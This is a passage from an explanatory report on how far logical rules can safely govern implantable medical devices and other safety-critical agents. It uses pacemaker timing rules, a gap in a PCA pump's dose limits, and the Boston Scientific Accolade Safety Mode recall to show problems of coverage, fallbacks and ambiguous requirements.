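# Limits of Logical Rules for Controlling Implantable Medical Devices and Other Safety-Critical Agents

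## Implants governed by logical rules

An implantable medical device is a machine that surgeons place inside the body, usually for years. The most familiar is the pacemaker, a sealed generator under the skin near the collarbone with leads (insulated wires) that run to the heart. It senses the heart's own electrical activity and delivers a small pulse when a beat does not come. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, also detects dangerously fast rhythms and treats them with bursts of pacing or a shock. An adaptive brain stimulator sends current through electrodes deep in the brain, for instance to ease symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and adjusts the current in response to brain signals it records. An implanted drug pump releases medicine from a reservoir, often into the fluid around the spinal cord, and clinicians refill it with a needle through the skin.

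These devices work without an operator present. A physician sets a pacemaker's parameters over a wireless link, sends the patient home, and may not check the device again for six months. Until then the pacemaker runs on its own algorithm, which is why *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) presents it as a standard example of software coupled to a physical process. Every computation uses power from a battery that cannot be recharged. The battery typically lasts five to ten years, and replacing the generator takes another operation.

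Implants also cannot always stop safely. A factory robot that meets a situation outside its program can usually halt and wait for a technician, but a pacemaker cannot if its patient has no reliable heart rhythm of their own. *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) points out that a late or missing pulse may be fatal. Wrong decisions do harm too. An ICD that withholds a needed shock leaves a lethal rhythm running, while a needless shock is painful and can itself disturb the heart. An opioid pump that delivers too much suppresses breathing, and one that stops suddenly lets the pain return and may cause withdrawal.

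Some of the most detailed work on rules for medical devices concerns the patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which is a bedside machine rather than an implant. It infuses pain relief into a vein at a low basal rate and gives an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button. At the request of the US Food and Drug Administration, the open PCA Pump Project published a full set of realistic development documents for such a pump, which researchers have since used as a case study. Their findings on writing and checking dose rules plausibly apply to implanted pumps too. When an alarm goes off, the bedside pump stops, or slows to a trickle that keeps the needle from clotting, and a nurse comes. That response carries over less well to an implant.

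### A pacemaker in two rules

A declarative rule states what must, may or must not hold, whereas procedural code gives the steps for bringing it about. In *Knowledge Representation, Reasoning, and the Design of Intelligent Agents*, Gelfond and Kahl similarly distinguish algorithmic languages, which describe sequences of actions, from declarative languages, which describe the properties of things and the relations between them. A rule-governed agent is a device or program that senses, decides and acts under declarative rules that fix or limit its decisions. The rules leave some agents more discretion than others, and a simple pacemaker has almost none. In *Paradigms of Computational Agency*, Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021) describe this discretion as a permitted region between obligations and prohibitions.

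A pacemaker with a single lead in a ventricle, one of the heart's lower chambers, could have two rules. It must pace if it has sensed no beat for 1,000 milliseconds (ms), equivalent to a rate of 60 beats a minute. It must also ignore any signal in the 250 ms after a beat, because the heart's electrical activity after a beat can look like a new beat. A paced beat counts as a beat under both rules, and the figures are illustrative.

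| Time (ms) | On the lead | What the device does | Next pulse due (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heartbeat | Counts it and restarts the clock | 1,000 |
| 180 | Aftermath of the same beat | Ignores it | 1,000 |
| 820 | Heartbeat | Counts it and restarts the clock | 1,820 |
| 1,820 | Nothing since 820 | Paces and restarts the clock | 2,820 |
| 1,990 | Aftermath of the pulse | Ignores it | 2,820 |
| 2,600 | Heartbeat | Counts it and restarts the clock | 3,600 |

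The second rule is needed at 1,990 ms. Without it, an aftermath 170 ms after every pulse would restart the clock, and a patient who depended on the device would get a pulse every 1,170 ms, or about 51 a minute instead of the 60 the physician had asked for.

A programmer could implement this behaviour with a loop that reads the lead every millisecond, compares a counter with 250 and with 1,000, and resets it. But the programmer has to decide some things that the rules leave open. If a heartbeat arrives in the same millisecond that the counter reaches 1,000, a loop that reads the lead first withholds the pulse, whereas one that tests the counter first delivers it. Both loops arguably follow the rule. The difference hardly matters to the patient here, but similar ambiguity in a larger rule set can matter.

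### Where the rules sit

Such rules can serve as the specification engineers build to, as the program that makes the decisions, or as a guard around another program. Marketed devices provide good evidence for using rules as a specification, but little for using them as a guard.

A specification consists of requirements, which are rules that engineers or clinicians write in ordinary language. The best public example for an implant is Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), in which almost every requirement is a sentence with the word "shall". Both rules in this report's example have counterparts there. The lower rate limit sets the longest allowable interval between pulses, and the ventricular refractory period is the time after a ventricular event during which further signals neither hold back nor trigger a pulse. The document is much larger than the example, with 18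 pacing modes, 25 programmable therapy parameters, and five operating states, exactly one of which may be active at a time. It also specifies a fallback mode, the fixed behaviour a device adopts when its normal rules cannot be applied. If the battery voltage drops so far that the generator's operation is no longer predictable, then recovers past a set level, the device restarts in plain ventricular pacing at 65 pulses a minute with a refractory period of 320 ms, whatever the physician had programmed.

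The company released this text for teaching and research and disclaimed any fitness for use in a product. The text describes a previous-generation pacemaker, but it is still the closest thing outsiders have to a manufacturer's own rules. In the same year, a software certification consortium based a challenge on it, hosted by McMaster University, and invited researchers to apply formal methods to it. Much of the academic work on pacemaker rules grew out of that challenge, so it relies on a realistic but dated document.

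Formalization, the translation of requirements into a logic that a computer can reason with, adds content to them. Boston Scientific's text has one magnet state. Holding a magnet over the chest makes the device pace at a fixed rate to show how much battery is left, and removing the magnet returns the device to its previous mode. *Analyzing Behavioural Scenarios over Tabular Specifications Using Model Checking* (2014) recasts the operating states as a table of old mode, event and new mode. Such a table does not record earlier modes, so the magnet state had to be split into four, one for each mode the device might have to return to.

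The rules can also serve as the program that chooses the actions. Every pacemaker that times its pulses as in the example, including those on the market, already behaves as a rule-governed agent, but engineers build the timing into ordinary software and circuits. Running the rules directly, with a logic engine choosing the actions, is still a research topic. Kowalski and Sadri (2016), in *Programming in Logic Without Logic Programming*, study direct execution in KELPS, a small language whose programs are sets of if–then rules. They define the meaning of the rules separately from their execution, so that a history of states and events is correct if it makes every rule true. They prove that their execution method produces only correct histories, but not all of them. The method makes a rule's "then" part true after the "if" part has come true, and never acts to prevent the "if" part from coming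 true.

This restriction matters for an ICD. A rule such as "if this rhythm occurs, deliver a shock" can be satisfied either by delivering the shock or by early, well-timed pacing that prevents the dangerous rhythm. A purely reactive engine will never use the second option unless someone writes a separate rule for it.

Finally, rules can guard a program that works in some other way. A runtime monitor watches a running device and reports when a rule is broken. A runtime enforcer alters the device's outputs to prevent the rule from being broken. Most enforcers in the earlier literature block or delay an offending action, which is unsuitable for a pacemaker because a late pulse is itself dangerous. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, therefore designed an enforcer that can only edit signals, not block or delay them.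 At each step it reads the signals from the heart, replaces them if they would already violate the rule, and passes them to the pacemaker program. It then reads the program's output and replaces that too if it would violate the rule. The enforcer must release exactly one output for each input, without delay, and leave compliant signals unchanged.

They prove that such a component can uphold a rule if and only if, from every state in which the rule is still intact, at least one combination of input and output keeps it intact. Some rules fail this test because they allow the device to reach a state from which every continuation is a violation. Sometimes a stricter version of the rule that keeps the device out of that state passes.

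Pinisetty and colleagues tried the enforcer on a pacemaker program connected to a simulated heart that they had deliberately made faulty. The rules prohibited simultaneous signals from the upper and lower chambers and simultaneous pulses to them. Enforcement raised the mean time per step by 12%, from about 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds. The added time is small, but its effect on a battery is a separate question. My reservation is that editing an input changes what the program receives but not what the heart does.

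If both heart chambers really do fire at once, they continue to do so while the program works from an edited record. The experiment also used a research model, so it is not evidence that marketed implants have a separate enforcer.

### Logics for time, choice and goals

Three families of formalism recur in this work. The event calculus describes how events start and stop conditions over time. Its central axiom is close to common sense: a condition holds at a given moment if some earlier event started it and nothing has stopped it since. In the pacemaker, a beat starts the condition "refractory", and the passing of 250 ms stops it. The calculus also handles quantities that change continuously. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, used it to formalize the PCA pump's requirements, with the total drug delivered as the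 central quantity. While a bolus runs, the total at time *t*₂ is

total(*t*₂) = total(*t*₁) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × flow rate,

where the flow rate is the basal rate plus the bolus rate, up to the pump's maximum. A press of the button starts the bolus unless the last one was too recent or the dose would pass a hard limit. Delivery of the full prescribed volume ends it, and so does any alarm. They chose this logic because its statements stay close to the sentences of the requirements, so that an error they find is more likely to be an error in the requirements than in their model.

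Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for the sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. Like other logic programming it rests on a closed-world assumption, which *Movement Analytics* (2022) paraphrases as "what is not known to be true, is false". In a pacemaker that assumption has clinical content, because the program treats the absence of a sensed beat as the absence of a beat. The two example rules look roughly like this:

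```
event(T)  if  beat(T)
event(T)  if  pace(T)
beat(T)   if  signal(T)  and no event in the 250 ms before T
pace(T)   if  event(T - 1000)  and no event between then and T
```

The translation gives the right answers on the timeline above, but it fails when the device is switched on in a patient whose heart is silent. Without a signal there is no beat, and so no event from which to count 1,000 ms. The program therefore never derives a pulse, although the English rule plainly requires one. Adding a line that counts switching on as an event fixes the fault.

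The same kind of program can express choice. The rules "it is a beat if it is not noise" and "it is noise if it is not a beat" together have two answer sets, one for each reading of a signal. Ten doubtful signals give 1,024 answer sets. An analyst can then use the solver to check whether a dangerous outcome appears in any of them. Vašíček and colleagues used their solver in this way to search for unfavourable values. *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) gives a procedure for turning event calculus descriptions into programs for answer set solvers, provided the domain is finite.

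The third family builds agents from beliefs, goals and plans. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Goals are the conditions it should bring about, and a plan is a series of actions it commits to. Gelfond and Kahl describe the resulting loop, in which the agent observes and updates its beliefs, selects a goal, searches for a plan, carries out the first part of it, and starts again. For a drug pump, the beliefs would include the dose given in the past hour, the goal would be adequate pain relief within the limit, and a bolus would be one of several plans.

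Many agent languages store goals as things to do, which makes goals hard to tell apart from plans. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, presents a language called GOAL, in which a goal is a state to be reached, and a logic for proving properties of its programs. A GOAL agent cannot have a goal that it believes is already achieved. This rule is sensible, but if a pacemaker built this way mistook noise for a heartbeat, it would drop its goal of producing a heartbeat. GOAL is a research language, and its published logic covers only simple true-or-false statements, not the timing and doses that an implant must handle.

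### The case for rules, and what it assumes

Logical rules are easier to inspect than code that a manufacturer writes and tests, or a controller trained on examples, which *Show, Don't Tell* (2024) proposes for pacemakers. A cardiologist who cannot read firmware can read "pace if no beat is sensed for 1,000 ms" and object to it. Rules are also easier to revise. Gelfond and Kahl call a program "elaboration tolerant" if a small change to the specification needs only a small change to the text.

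A second reason is explanation. The solver that Vašíček and colleagues used can return, with each answer, the full tree of rules and facts behind it, and they regard such explanations as necessary in safety-critical systems for both legal and engineering reasons. Hospitals already value rules for similar reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies of rule engines that give clinicians alerts and recommendations. They describe the approach as transparent and interpretable, and report measured benefits, including 30% reductions in adverse drug events. But in those systems a clinician usually reviews the output before it affects the patient, so the review is evidence that people can work with explicit rules, and provides little evidence about rules that act alone inside a body.

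The most ambitious reason for using logical rules is that they make proof possible. Testing covers only a sample of a device's behaviour, whereas a precise rule allows a claim about all of it to be proved. Model checking, for example, automatically and exhaustively searches a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. This can lead people to infer that a device is safe because its rules have been checked and it obeys them.

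That inference depends on unstated premises. The following is a reconstruction of the argument. Each of the works named above relies on part of it, but none sets it out in full.

1. The rules cover every hazardous situation.
2. They mean what their authors meant, and the device can obey all of them together.
3. The device can tell when each rule applies.
4. Engineers can analyse the rules, and the device can run them, at the size a real product needs.
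5. Engineers can show that the device obeys the rules.
6. Obeying the rules keeps the patient safe.

Coverage comes first because a device can follow all its rules in a situation that none of them addresses. The two-rule pacemaker has no rule for a failing battery, so it could follow both rules and still endanger the patient when the voltage fell. Gaps can also be less obvious. Vašíček and colleagues found that the PCA pump's carefully written requirements still allowed an overdose.

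The premise about meaning guards against the silent-heart fault, in which the formal rules were well formed but were not the ones intended. A related requirement is consistency, meaning that all the rules can be obeyed together. One PCA pump requirement is that the pump deliver a bolus when the patient presses the button, and another forbids a bolus too soon after the last. Read literally, they leave no correct response to an early press. A human reader sees at once that the prohibition should take priority, but someone has to state that explicitly for a computer.

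Even with complete and consistent rules, a device can respond only to what it senses. Suppose a damaged lead produces a burst of electrical noise every 600 ms. Each burst falls outside the 250 ms window, so the device counts it as a beat, restarts the clock and never paces. The device has followed both rules exactly, but a patient without a heart rhythm of their own is in cardiac arrest. To address this hazard, Boston Scientific required the device to pace at fixed times during continuous noise, regardless of what it senses. This works only if the device recognises the noise as noise.

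Scale matters because someone has to check the other premises. If each of the specification's 25 therapy parameters had only two settings, there would be more than 33 million combinations, even before the analysis accounted for heartbeats. If the analysis is too large to finish, it cannot confirm that the rules are consistent and cover every case. The device must also be able to run the rules. A logic engine that takes minutes is too slow when the heart needs a response within a second, and a fast engine that drains the battery means the patient needs another operation sooner.

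*Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* notes that bugs occur even in pacemakers, so compliance with the rules has to be shown for the actual hardware and code the patient carries. A proof about a model of the device may not even settle how the model itself behaves. *Show, Don't Tell* reports that when Méry and Singh formalized the 2007 specification in 2011, they found that static proof was not enough and that they also had to run the model's functions to find deadlocks and logic errors.

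The last premise connects the rules to the body. Both example rules cover when the device sends a pulse, but not whether the heart responds. Heart muscle contracts only if the pulse exceeds a threshold, which varies between patients and can rise over time. A pacemaker whose pulses have become too weak can deliver every one on schedule without making the heart contract. To find such a failure before it affects a patient, engineers need to test the device on a body model, which is a mathematical stand-in for the heart, metabolism or nerves. The test results can be no more reliable than the physiology built into the model.

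## Situations that no rule covers

The argument for rule-governed implants starts from the premise that the rules cover every hazardous situation. Engineers and logicians call this kind of coverage "completeness", but they use the word for at least three different properties, and a rule set can have one without the others.

The weakest test of coverage requires the device to have some response to every input in every state. The two-rule pacemaker passes. At any millisecond, the lead either carries a signal or does not, the last beat lies either inside or outside the 250 ms window, and the 1,000 ms have either run out or not. The rules allow at least one response in every combination. A computer can check this from the rules alone, for instance by looking for empty cells in a table of states and events. This check would not reveal that the pacemaker lacks a rule for a failing battery, because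 battery voltage is not one of the device's inputs.

Safety engineers usually want something stronger: a rule for every known hazard. Someone lists the ways the device could hurt the patient, and a reviewer checks that at least one rule deals with each. This check misses any hazard that is not on the list. The premise is stronger still, because it also covers hazards that nobody has thought of.

Logicians call a proof system complete if it can prove every statement that follows from the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that ordinary first-order logic has such a system. In 1931 he showed that no consistent, computable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can settle every arithmetical statement. Both theorems concern what follows from rules already written down, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem is not the reason rule sets for implants have gaps. If a pump's rules put no limit on its baseline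 flow, even a perfect theorem prover can at best confirm that the limit is missing.

### Exceptions without end

A rule about the physical world holds only under certain conditions, and nobody can list them all because there is always another to add. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem. His example, in a 1980 paper, was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat can be used only if it has oars and rowlocks, if these are unbroken and fit each other, if the hull does not leak, and so on.

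The rule "Pace if no beat is sensed for 1,000 ms" has the same weakness. It keeps the patient's heart beating as long as the lead is intact, its tip still touches heart muscle, the battery can supply the pulse, and the lead isn't picking up electrical signals from a surgeon's cutting tool.

Some of these conditions are very obscure. Certain pacemakers check after each pulse whether the heart has responded, and send a back-up pulse if it has not. *Automatic Capture Verification in Pacemakers (Autocapture)* describes a case from 2001 in which the back-up pulse did not come and the patient's ventricles stood still for 8 seconds. The device measured its battery drain for 10 seconds every 11.25 minutes and could not send back-up pulses during that time. The patient's pacing threshold happened to rise during one of these measurements.

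Each function worked as intended, and two multicentre studies that followed patients for up to a year had found the algorithm safe. The device spent only about 1.5% of its time measuring, so a trial could easily miss the combination. A software correction cut the measurement to once a day and raised the output by 1 volt during each measurement. The gap became much rarer, but the threshold could presumably still rise above the output at the wrong moment.

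Logic programmers handle open-ended exceptions with default rules. A default rule applies unless the program can derive an exception to it, and under the closed-world assumption the program treats any exception it cannot derive as absent. In the drug pump program that Vašíček and colleagues wrote, a requested bolus starts unless the program can derive a reason to refuse it.

Suppose a pump running such a program restarts and loses its record of the past few hours. The program can no longer derive a refusal, so the patient gets the bolus. This happens because of where the programmer put the word "not", rather than because a clinician decided that a patient with an unknown dosing history should receive more opioid.

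A programmer can also reverse the rule, so that a bolus starts only if the program can establish that the dose so far is low enough. If the records are lost, the pump then withholds the bolus. This is probably the better default for a bedside pump, since a patient in pain can call a nurse. The equivalent rule for a pacemaker would be "pace only if it is established that the heart has not beaten". A pacemaker with this rule would withhold its pulses whenever it could not read the lead, which could kill a patient who has no heart rhythm of their own.

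The cautious choice differs from device to device. Answer set programming has a second kind of negation, which separates "known to be false" from "not known to be true". Programmers can use it to write a separate rule for missing information, but they still have to choose what the device should do in that case.

### A missing limit in the PCA pump

Much simpler gaps than these can also remain after careful work. The requirements for the PCA pump, a bedside machine, cap the volume of drug it may deliver over a set period, such as four hours. When the patient presses the button, the pump calculates the total it would have delivered over that period by the end of the new bolus. If that total would exceed the cap, the pump does not deliver the bolus. A similar requirement covers the slower bolus that a clinician can order.

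Vašíček and colleagues found that no requirement applied the cap on total drug delivered to the baseline flow. A pump that has just started has little dosing history, so it can approve several boluses early on. The baseline flow then keeps adding drug, even after the total passes the cap. The people who wrote the specification confirmed that they had left the requirement out by mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a pump starts at time 0 with a baseline flow of 1 ml an hour and a cap of 5 ml in any four hours. The patient asks for 1 ml boluses at 0:30, 1:00 and 1:30. For simplicity, each bolus goes in instantly.

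| Time | Event | Delivered in the past four hours (ml) | Against the 5 ml cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | First bolus | 1.5 | Passes the check |
| 1:00 | Second bolus | 3.0 | Passes the check |
| 1:30 | Third bolus | 4.5 | Passes the check |
| 2:00 | Baseline flow only | 5.0 | Reaches the cap |
| 3:00 | Baseline flow only | 6.0 | 1 ml over |
| 4:00 | Baseline flow only | 7.0 | 2 ml over |
| 4:30 | First bolus drops out of the period | 6.0 | 1 ml over |
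| 5:00 | Second bolus drops out | 5.0 | Back at the cap |

The excess peaks at 2 ml between 4:00 and 4:30. The patient is over the limit for a total of three hours without pressing the button again.

Pressing the button again would have helped, because the requirement that makes the pump refuse an excessive bolus also makes it slow to a trickle and issue a warning. In the example, a request at 2:00 would have taken the total to 6 ml, so the pump would have refused it and slowed down. But this protection depends on the patient asking for more, which becomes less likely as the overdose gets worse and the drug makes the patient drowsier.

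Ordinary testing can miss such a fault because, as Vašíček and colleagues remark, a tester has to be lucky to pick the times that reveal it. They simulated a pump that started at minute 60, with a cap that left room for two and a half boluses in four hours. When boluses were requested at minutes 300, 340 and 380, the pump blocked the third and no overdose occurred. When they were requested at minutes 100, 140 and 180, the pump exceeded the cap by up to half a millilitre from about minute 295 to minute 340.

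To rely less on luck, they used abduction, in which a solver searches for assumptions that would make a given statement true, in this case that the pump exceeds its cap. They took an everyday scenario from the specification, in which the pump starts at minute 60 and the patient asks for one bolus at minute 120. They fixed these events and left open the size of the cap and the length of the period it applies to. To keep the answers meaningful, they required the period to be longer than a bolus and the cap to be large enough for a full period of baseline flow. The solver returned four sets of values that led to an overdose.

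In one of them, the period was 91 minutes and the cap lay between 9.1 and 10.1 ml, which implies a baseline flow of 0.1 ml a minute. At minute 120, the pump has run for an hour and delivered 6 ml. It then gives a 1 ml bolus, which brings the total to about 7 ml, still well below the cap. If the cap is 9.1 ml, the total reaches it at minute 141 and rises to 10.1 ml by minute 151, an overdose of 1 ml.

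A clinician would be unlikely to prescribe that cap, because it leaves room for less than one bolus on top of the baseline. But that cap reveals the same missing rule as the more realistic scenario with three boluses, and the solver found it in a script in which nothing was supposed to go wrong.

Vašíček and colleagues then added the missing requirement and repeated the search. The solver found no overdose, though they note that this is not a proof. Finding an overdose establishes a gap in the requirements, provided that the translation into logic is faithful, but a failed search rules out an overdose only in the part of the space it covered. This search varied two numbers within a single sequence of events, so another sequence, perhaps with a clinician's bolus between two of the patient's, might still lead to an overdose. They would have liked to leave the events open as well, but the solver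 might then never finish. Their model also omits some requirements, such as those on the pump's physical properties, so no search of it can find hazards related to them.

Finding a gap in the rules also doesn't show how to fill it. In the invented example, one repair would stop the baseline flow when the total reaches the cap. The patient would get all three boluses and then nothing from 2:00 to 4:00. Another repair would make the bolus check count the baseline flow still to come. Baseline flow uses 4 ml of the 5 ml cap over four hours, so the pump would grant the bolus at 0:30 and refuse any other until 4:30. Both repairs keep the total within the cap, and only a clinician can judge which treats the pain better.

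### Hazard analysis and the catch-all rule

Defenders of rules can reasonably reply that safety rules should come from hazard analysis, a family of methods for finding dangers systematically, rather than from thinking of dangers one at a time. An analyst can start from a harm and work backwards through everything that could cause it, or start from each component and ask what happens if it fails. Each finding becomes a requirement. Someone working backwards from "too much drug" would list every way the drug reaches the patient, and would probably consider the baseline flow early on.

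The pump's documents suggest that listing hazards may not be enough. They include exception cases, which are scripts for things that go wrong, and in one of these the pump prevents an overdose by reducing the flow. The script makes no exemption for baseline delivery. The hazard had therefore been identified, but the protection for baseline delivery was lost somewhere between the script and the requirements. Hazard analysis would still have been worth doing, but someone also has to check that the rules fully cover each hazard on the list.

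Engineers can cover situations the analysis misses by adding a catch-all rule that triggers the fallback mode when no other rule applies. The rule set then has a rule for every situation, so coverage is easy to achieve in a formal sense.

The catch-all has two weaknesses. It would not have stopped the pump overdose, because the rule to keep delivering the baseline flow already applied there. A device also cannot detect that it is in a situation its designers overlooked, so in practice the trigger has to be a detectable symptom of trouble, such as repeated restarts. One fixed behaviour then has to be safe for every patient, whatever the cause.

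### Safety Mode in Boston Scientific's pacemakers

Boston Scientific's Accolade family of pacemakers has been a large, unplanned trial of this idea. The family includes cardiac resynchronization pacemakers (CRT-Ps), which pace both ventricles to coordinate a failing heart, and every device in it has a fallback called Safety Mode. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Pacemaker Recall*, the mode exists for failures of critical components, and a device enters it after three power-on resets within 48 hours. The number of resets is a good trigger for a catch-all because no one has to have foreseen the fault.

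The fault in this case was in the battery. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traces it to how some production workers processed battery cathodes before September 2018. Higher concentrations of lithium salts could later raise the battery's impedance, its resistance to delivering current. Such a battery can still run ordinary pacing for years. But when the pacemaker does something that takes more power, such as communicating by radio or checking its memory, the voltage may dip below a minimum, and the device then resets itself. The reset ends the demanding task, which is a sensible response to a single dip. After three resets in two days, the device permanently enters Safety Mode, and surgeons have to replace it.

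Clinicians cannot change the settings of Safety Mode, which the company's notice lists.

| Setting | Fixed value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Ventricle only, on demand (both ventricles in CRT-Ps) | No coordination with the upper chambers |
| Rate | 72.5 pulses a minute | Same rate at rest and during exertion |
| Output | 5.0 volts for 1.0 ms | Strong pulse, heavy use of the battery |
| Sensitivity | 0.25 millivolts, with automatic adjustment | The device responds to very faint signals |
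| Electrodes | Lead tip and generator case (unipolar) | The circuit spans part of the chest |
| Refractory period | 250 ms | The device ignores signals just after a beat |
| Continuous noise | Pacing at a fixed rate | Protection if the device recognises the noise |
| Magnet | No response | Clinicians cannot use a magnet to force fixed-rate pacing |

Most of these settings make sense for a device with an unknown fault. A strong pulse will probably work even if the heart has become harder to stimulate, and high sensitivity reduces the risk of pacing on top of a natural beat. Unipolar operation needs only one working conductor in the lead.

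Combining high sensitivity with unipolar sensing is hazardous. Salukhe, Wright and colleagues explain in *A Fortuitous Syncope* (2008) that the electrodes of a unipolar circuit are about 100 to 150 mm apart, compared with up to about 8 mm in a dedicated bipolar lead, where both electrodes are near the tip. The wide circuit picks up electrical activity from the chest muscles, and a pacemaker can register those signals as heartbeats and withhold its pulses.

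Someone with a reliable rhythm of their own may hardly notice a few missing pulses, but a patient who depends on the pacemaker can faint or die. Boston Scientific said the patients at risk were those whose own rhythm is inadequate, those who need their heart chambers coordinated, and those susceptible to muscle interference. It warned that the exercises clinicians use to provoke such interference do not reliably show who is susceptible.

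The fallback is also poorly suited to this fault. Its strong pulses drain an already failing battery faster, so the usual three-month reserve for arranging a replacement may not last. During the replacement operation, electric cutting tools can make the device withhold pacing. Pacing can also stop when the surgeon lifts the generator out of its pocket, because the case is one of the two electrodes. Arrhythmia Alliance, a British charity, advises that patients who depend on pacing may need a temporary pacing wire for the procedure.

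In December 2024 the company's advisory covered about 203,000 devices, roughly 13% of the family. The company had confirmed 697 malfunctions. About 70% of the switches to Safety Mode had happened during clinic checks, where staff could respond, but two patients who depended on pacing had died after switches outside a clinic. The FDA's notice on that recall listed 832 injuries. By 18 March 2026, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries.

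The FDA does not break the injuries down. Boston Scientific had described early replacement as the most common outcome, so many of the injuries may be additional operations rather than failures of pacing. Such an operation still harms the patient, who would not otherwise have needed it.

The repair had unlisted exceptions too. In August 2025 the company released software that tests the battery and, if the impedance is too high, turns off the long-range radio link before it can cause resets. The FDA reports that the link did not always stay off, and that a magnet near the device could make it misread the battery test, so some patients lost their radio link unnecessarily. The rule "turn off the radio if the battery fails its test" is sound except near a magnet, and the designers had evidently not allowed for that exception.

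A second update, in March 2026, corrected both faults and a third the company had found internally. All Accolade-family devices should receive it. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) says the update effectively mitigates the risk of high impedance triggering Safety Mode outside the clinic. But the letter also extends the advisory to every CRT-P and every dual-chamber model with the larger battery. Each of these has a 7.6% chance that high impedance will cause it to lose its radio link and need early replacement, which shortens its projected life by about 11% on average.

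Some risk also remains in the clinic, when staff communicate with the device through a wand held over it. This risk affects patients who depend on pacing, have no remote monitoring, and have one of those models with three years or less of battery life left. The company is working on another update to improve the battery test. In May 2026 the FDA marked its original warning, *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), as out of date and referred readers to the March correction.

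### Whether any behaviour is safe for every patient

Safety Mode may simply be a poor fallback, in which case a better catch-all could still work. Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*. They searched the FDA's adverse event database for reports from 2014 to 2024 on Safety Mode and the equivalent modes of two competitors, Abbott and Medtronic. Of 648 major events, such as fainting, falls and cardiac arrest, 537 involved Safety Mode.

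Those counts can't be converted to rates because they don't show how many devices entered each mode. A widespread battery fault in one company's products would also raise that company's count, however good the fallback was. The descriptions of the events are better evidence. Reports mentioned withheld pacing or false sensing in 204 of the 354 fainting episodes in Safety Mode, and in none of the 71 in the other two modes. Bahbah and colleagues conclude that Safety Mode may be unsafe for patients who depend on pacing, and attribute most of the harm to its high sensitivity.

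They also show that withheld pacing in Safety Mode was a known hazard before the Accolade recall. Boston Scientific announced in 2021 that high battery impedance could trigger Safety Mode in an earlier family, Ingenio. In 2023 it said that the mode might interrupt pacing for about 20 seconds, and that three patients who depended on pacing had died. The devices already in patients at the time of the Accolade recall still had the old fallback.

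A lower sensitivity and bipolar sensing would probably have prevented many of these episodes, but these settings do not suit every patient either. Sasaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent ventricular pacing suppression owing to P-wave oversensing with automatic sensitivity adjustment*, describe a pacemaker that withheld ventricular pulses because it registered activity in the upper chambers as ventricular beats. They advise that switching to unipolar sensing can correct this fault when a lower sensitivity alone does not. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* documents the opposite problem in patients whose pacemakers had an automatic "safety switch" to unipolar operation. After the switch, lead noise could make a device withhold pacing. Two patients with significant pauses had early surgery.

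A fallback that ignored all signals and paced at a fixed rate could not withhold a pulse by mistake, so it would suit a patient whose heart has no rhythm of its own. But in a patient whose heart is still beating, the pulses compete with the natural beats, and a pulse that arrives at a vulnerable moment can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm.

Clinicians already face this choice when a patient with a pacemaker needs an MRI scan, since the scanner can interfere with the pacemaker's sensing. *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports the use of a decision tree to choose a safe mode for each case. The tree led to fixed-rate pacing in 34 of 50 cases and no pacing in the other 16, and there were no complications. The hazard was the same each time, but no pacing, which was safe in those 16 cases, would have been dangerous in some of the others.

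On this evidence, no single pacemaker behaviour is safe for every patient. The same is probably true of implanted opioid pumps, since either continuing or stopping the drug can cause harm.

Alternatively, the physician could prescribe the fallback for each patient along with the ordinary settings. The scans show that experts can make such a choice well, although they made it for a short, supervised procedure. An implant that needs its fallback has no expert at hand and must use a choice stored earlier. The fault that triggers the fallback could also have corrupted the memory that holds the patient's settings, which may be one reason why Boston Scientific fixed the settings of Safety Mode.

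A small set of hard-wired fallbacks, with robust storage of which one applies, might reduce that risk, but the choice could still go out of date. The Accolade fault appears in roughly the last four years of a battery's life, and by then a patient who had a reliable rhythm at implantation may have lost it. The physician would therefore have to review the fallback at every check-up, as carefully as the everyday settings.

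## Ambiguous and contradictory rules

A rule set that addresses every hazard must still meet the second premise, that the rules mean what their authors intended and that the device can obey all of them at once. This is hard to check because a computer can compare a formula only with other formulas, and the author's intention exists only in an English sentence and in the author's head.

### From a sentence to a formula

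To formalize a requirement, an engineer picks variables for the things it mentions, rewrites it as a condition on those variables, and adds background facts, such as that a flow rate is never negative. Most safety requirements become an implication, "if P then Q", where P is a situation and Q is what must hold in it. An implication is false only when P holds and Q does not, so a rule about cold fluid is automatically satisfied while the fluid is warm.

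Each of these steps can go wrong without producing an error message. Take a hemodialysis machine, a bedside device that pumps a patient's blood through a filter, where a fluid called dialysate carries away waste. One of its requirements reads "The DF temperature parameter must be within 33 to 40°C", where DF is the dialysate. At least three formulas fit that sentence:

```
33 < T < 40
33 ≤ T ≤ 40
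33 < T ≤ 40
```

All three versions are valid. They give different results at exactly 33 and exactly 40°C, and the English wording does not specify which result is correct. An engineer who writes down one version may not notice having made a choice, and any later proof will apply only to that version.

The difference between 33.0 and 33.1°C hardly matters to a patient, but the same doubt is more serious where two ranges meet. The machine's requirements limit air in the line to 0.2 mL when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and to 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400 mL/min". A flow of 200 mL/min is the sort of round number a clinician would set, yet the requirements give two different limits for it if both ranges include 200, and no limit if neither does.

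### Translating each requirement several times

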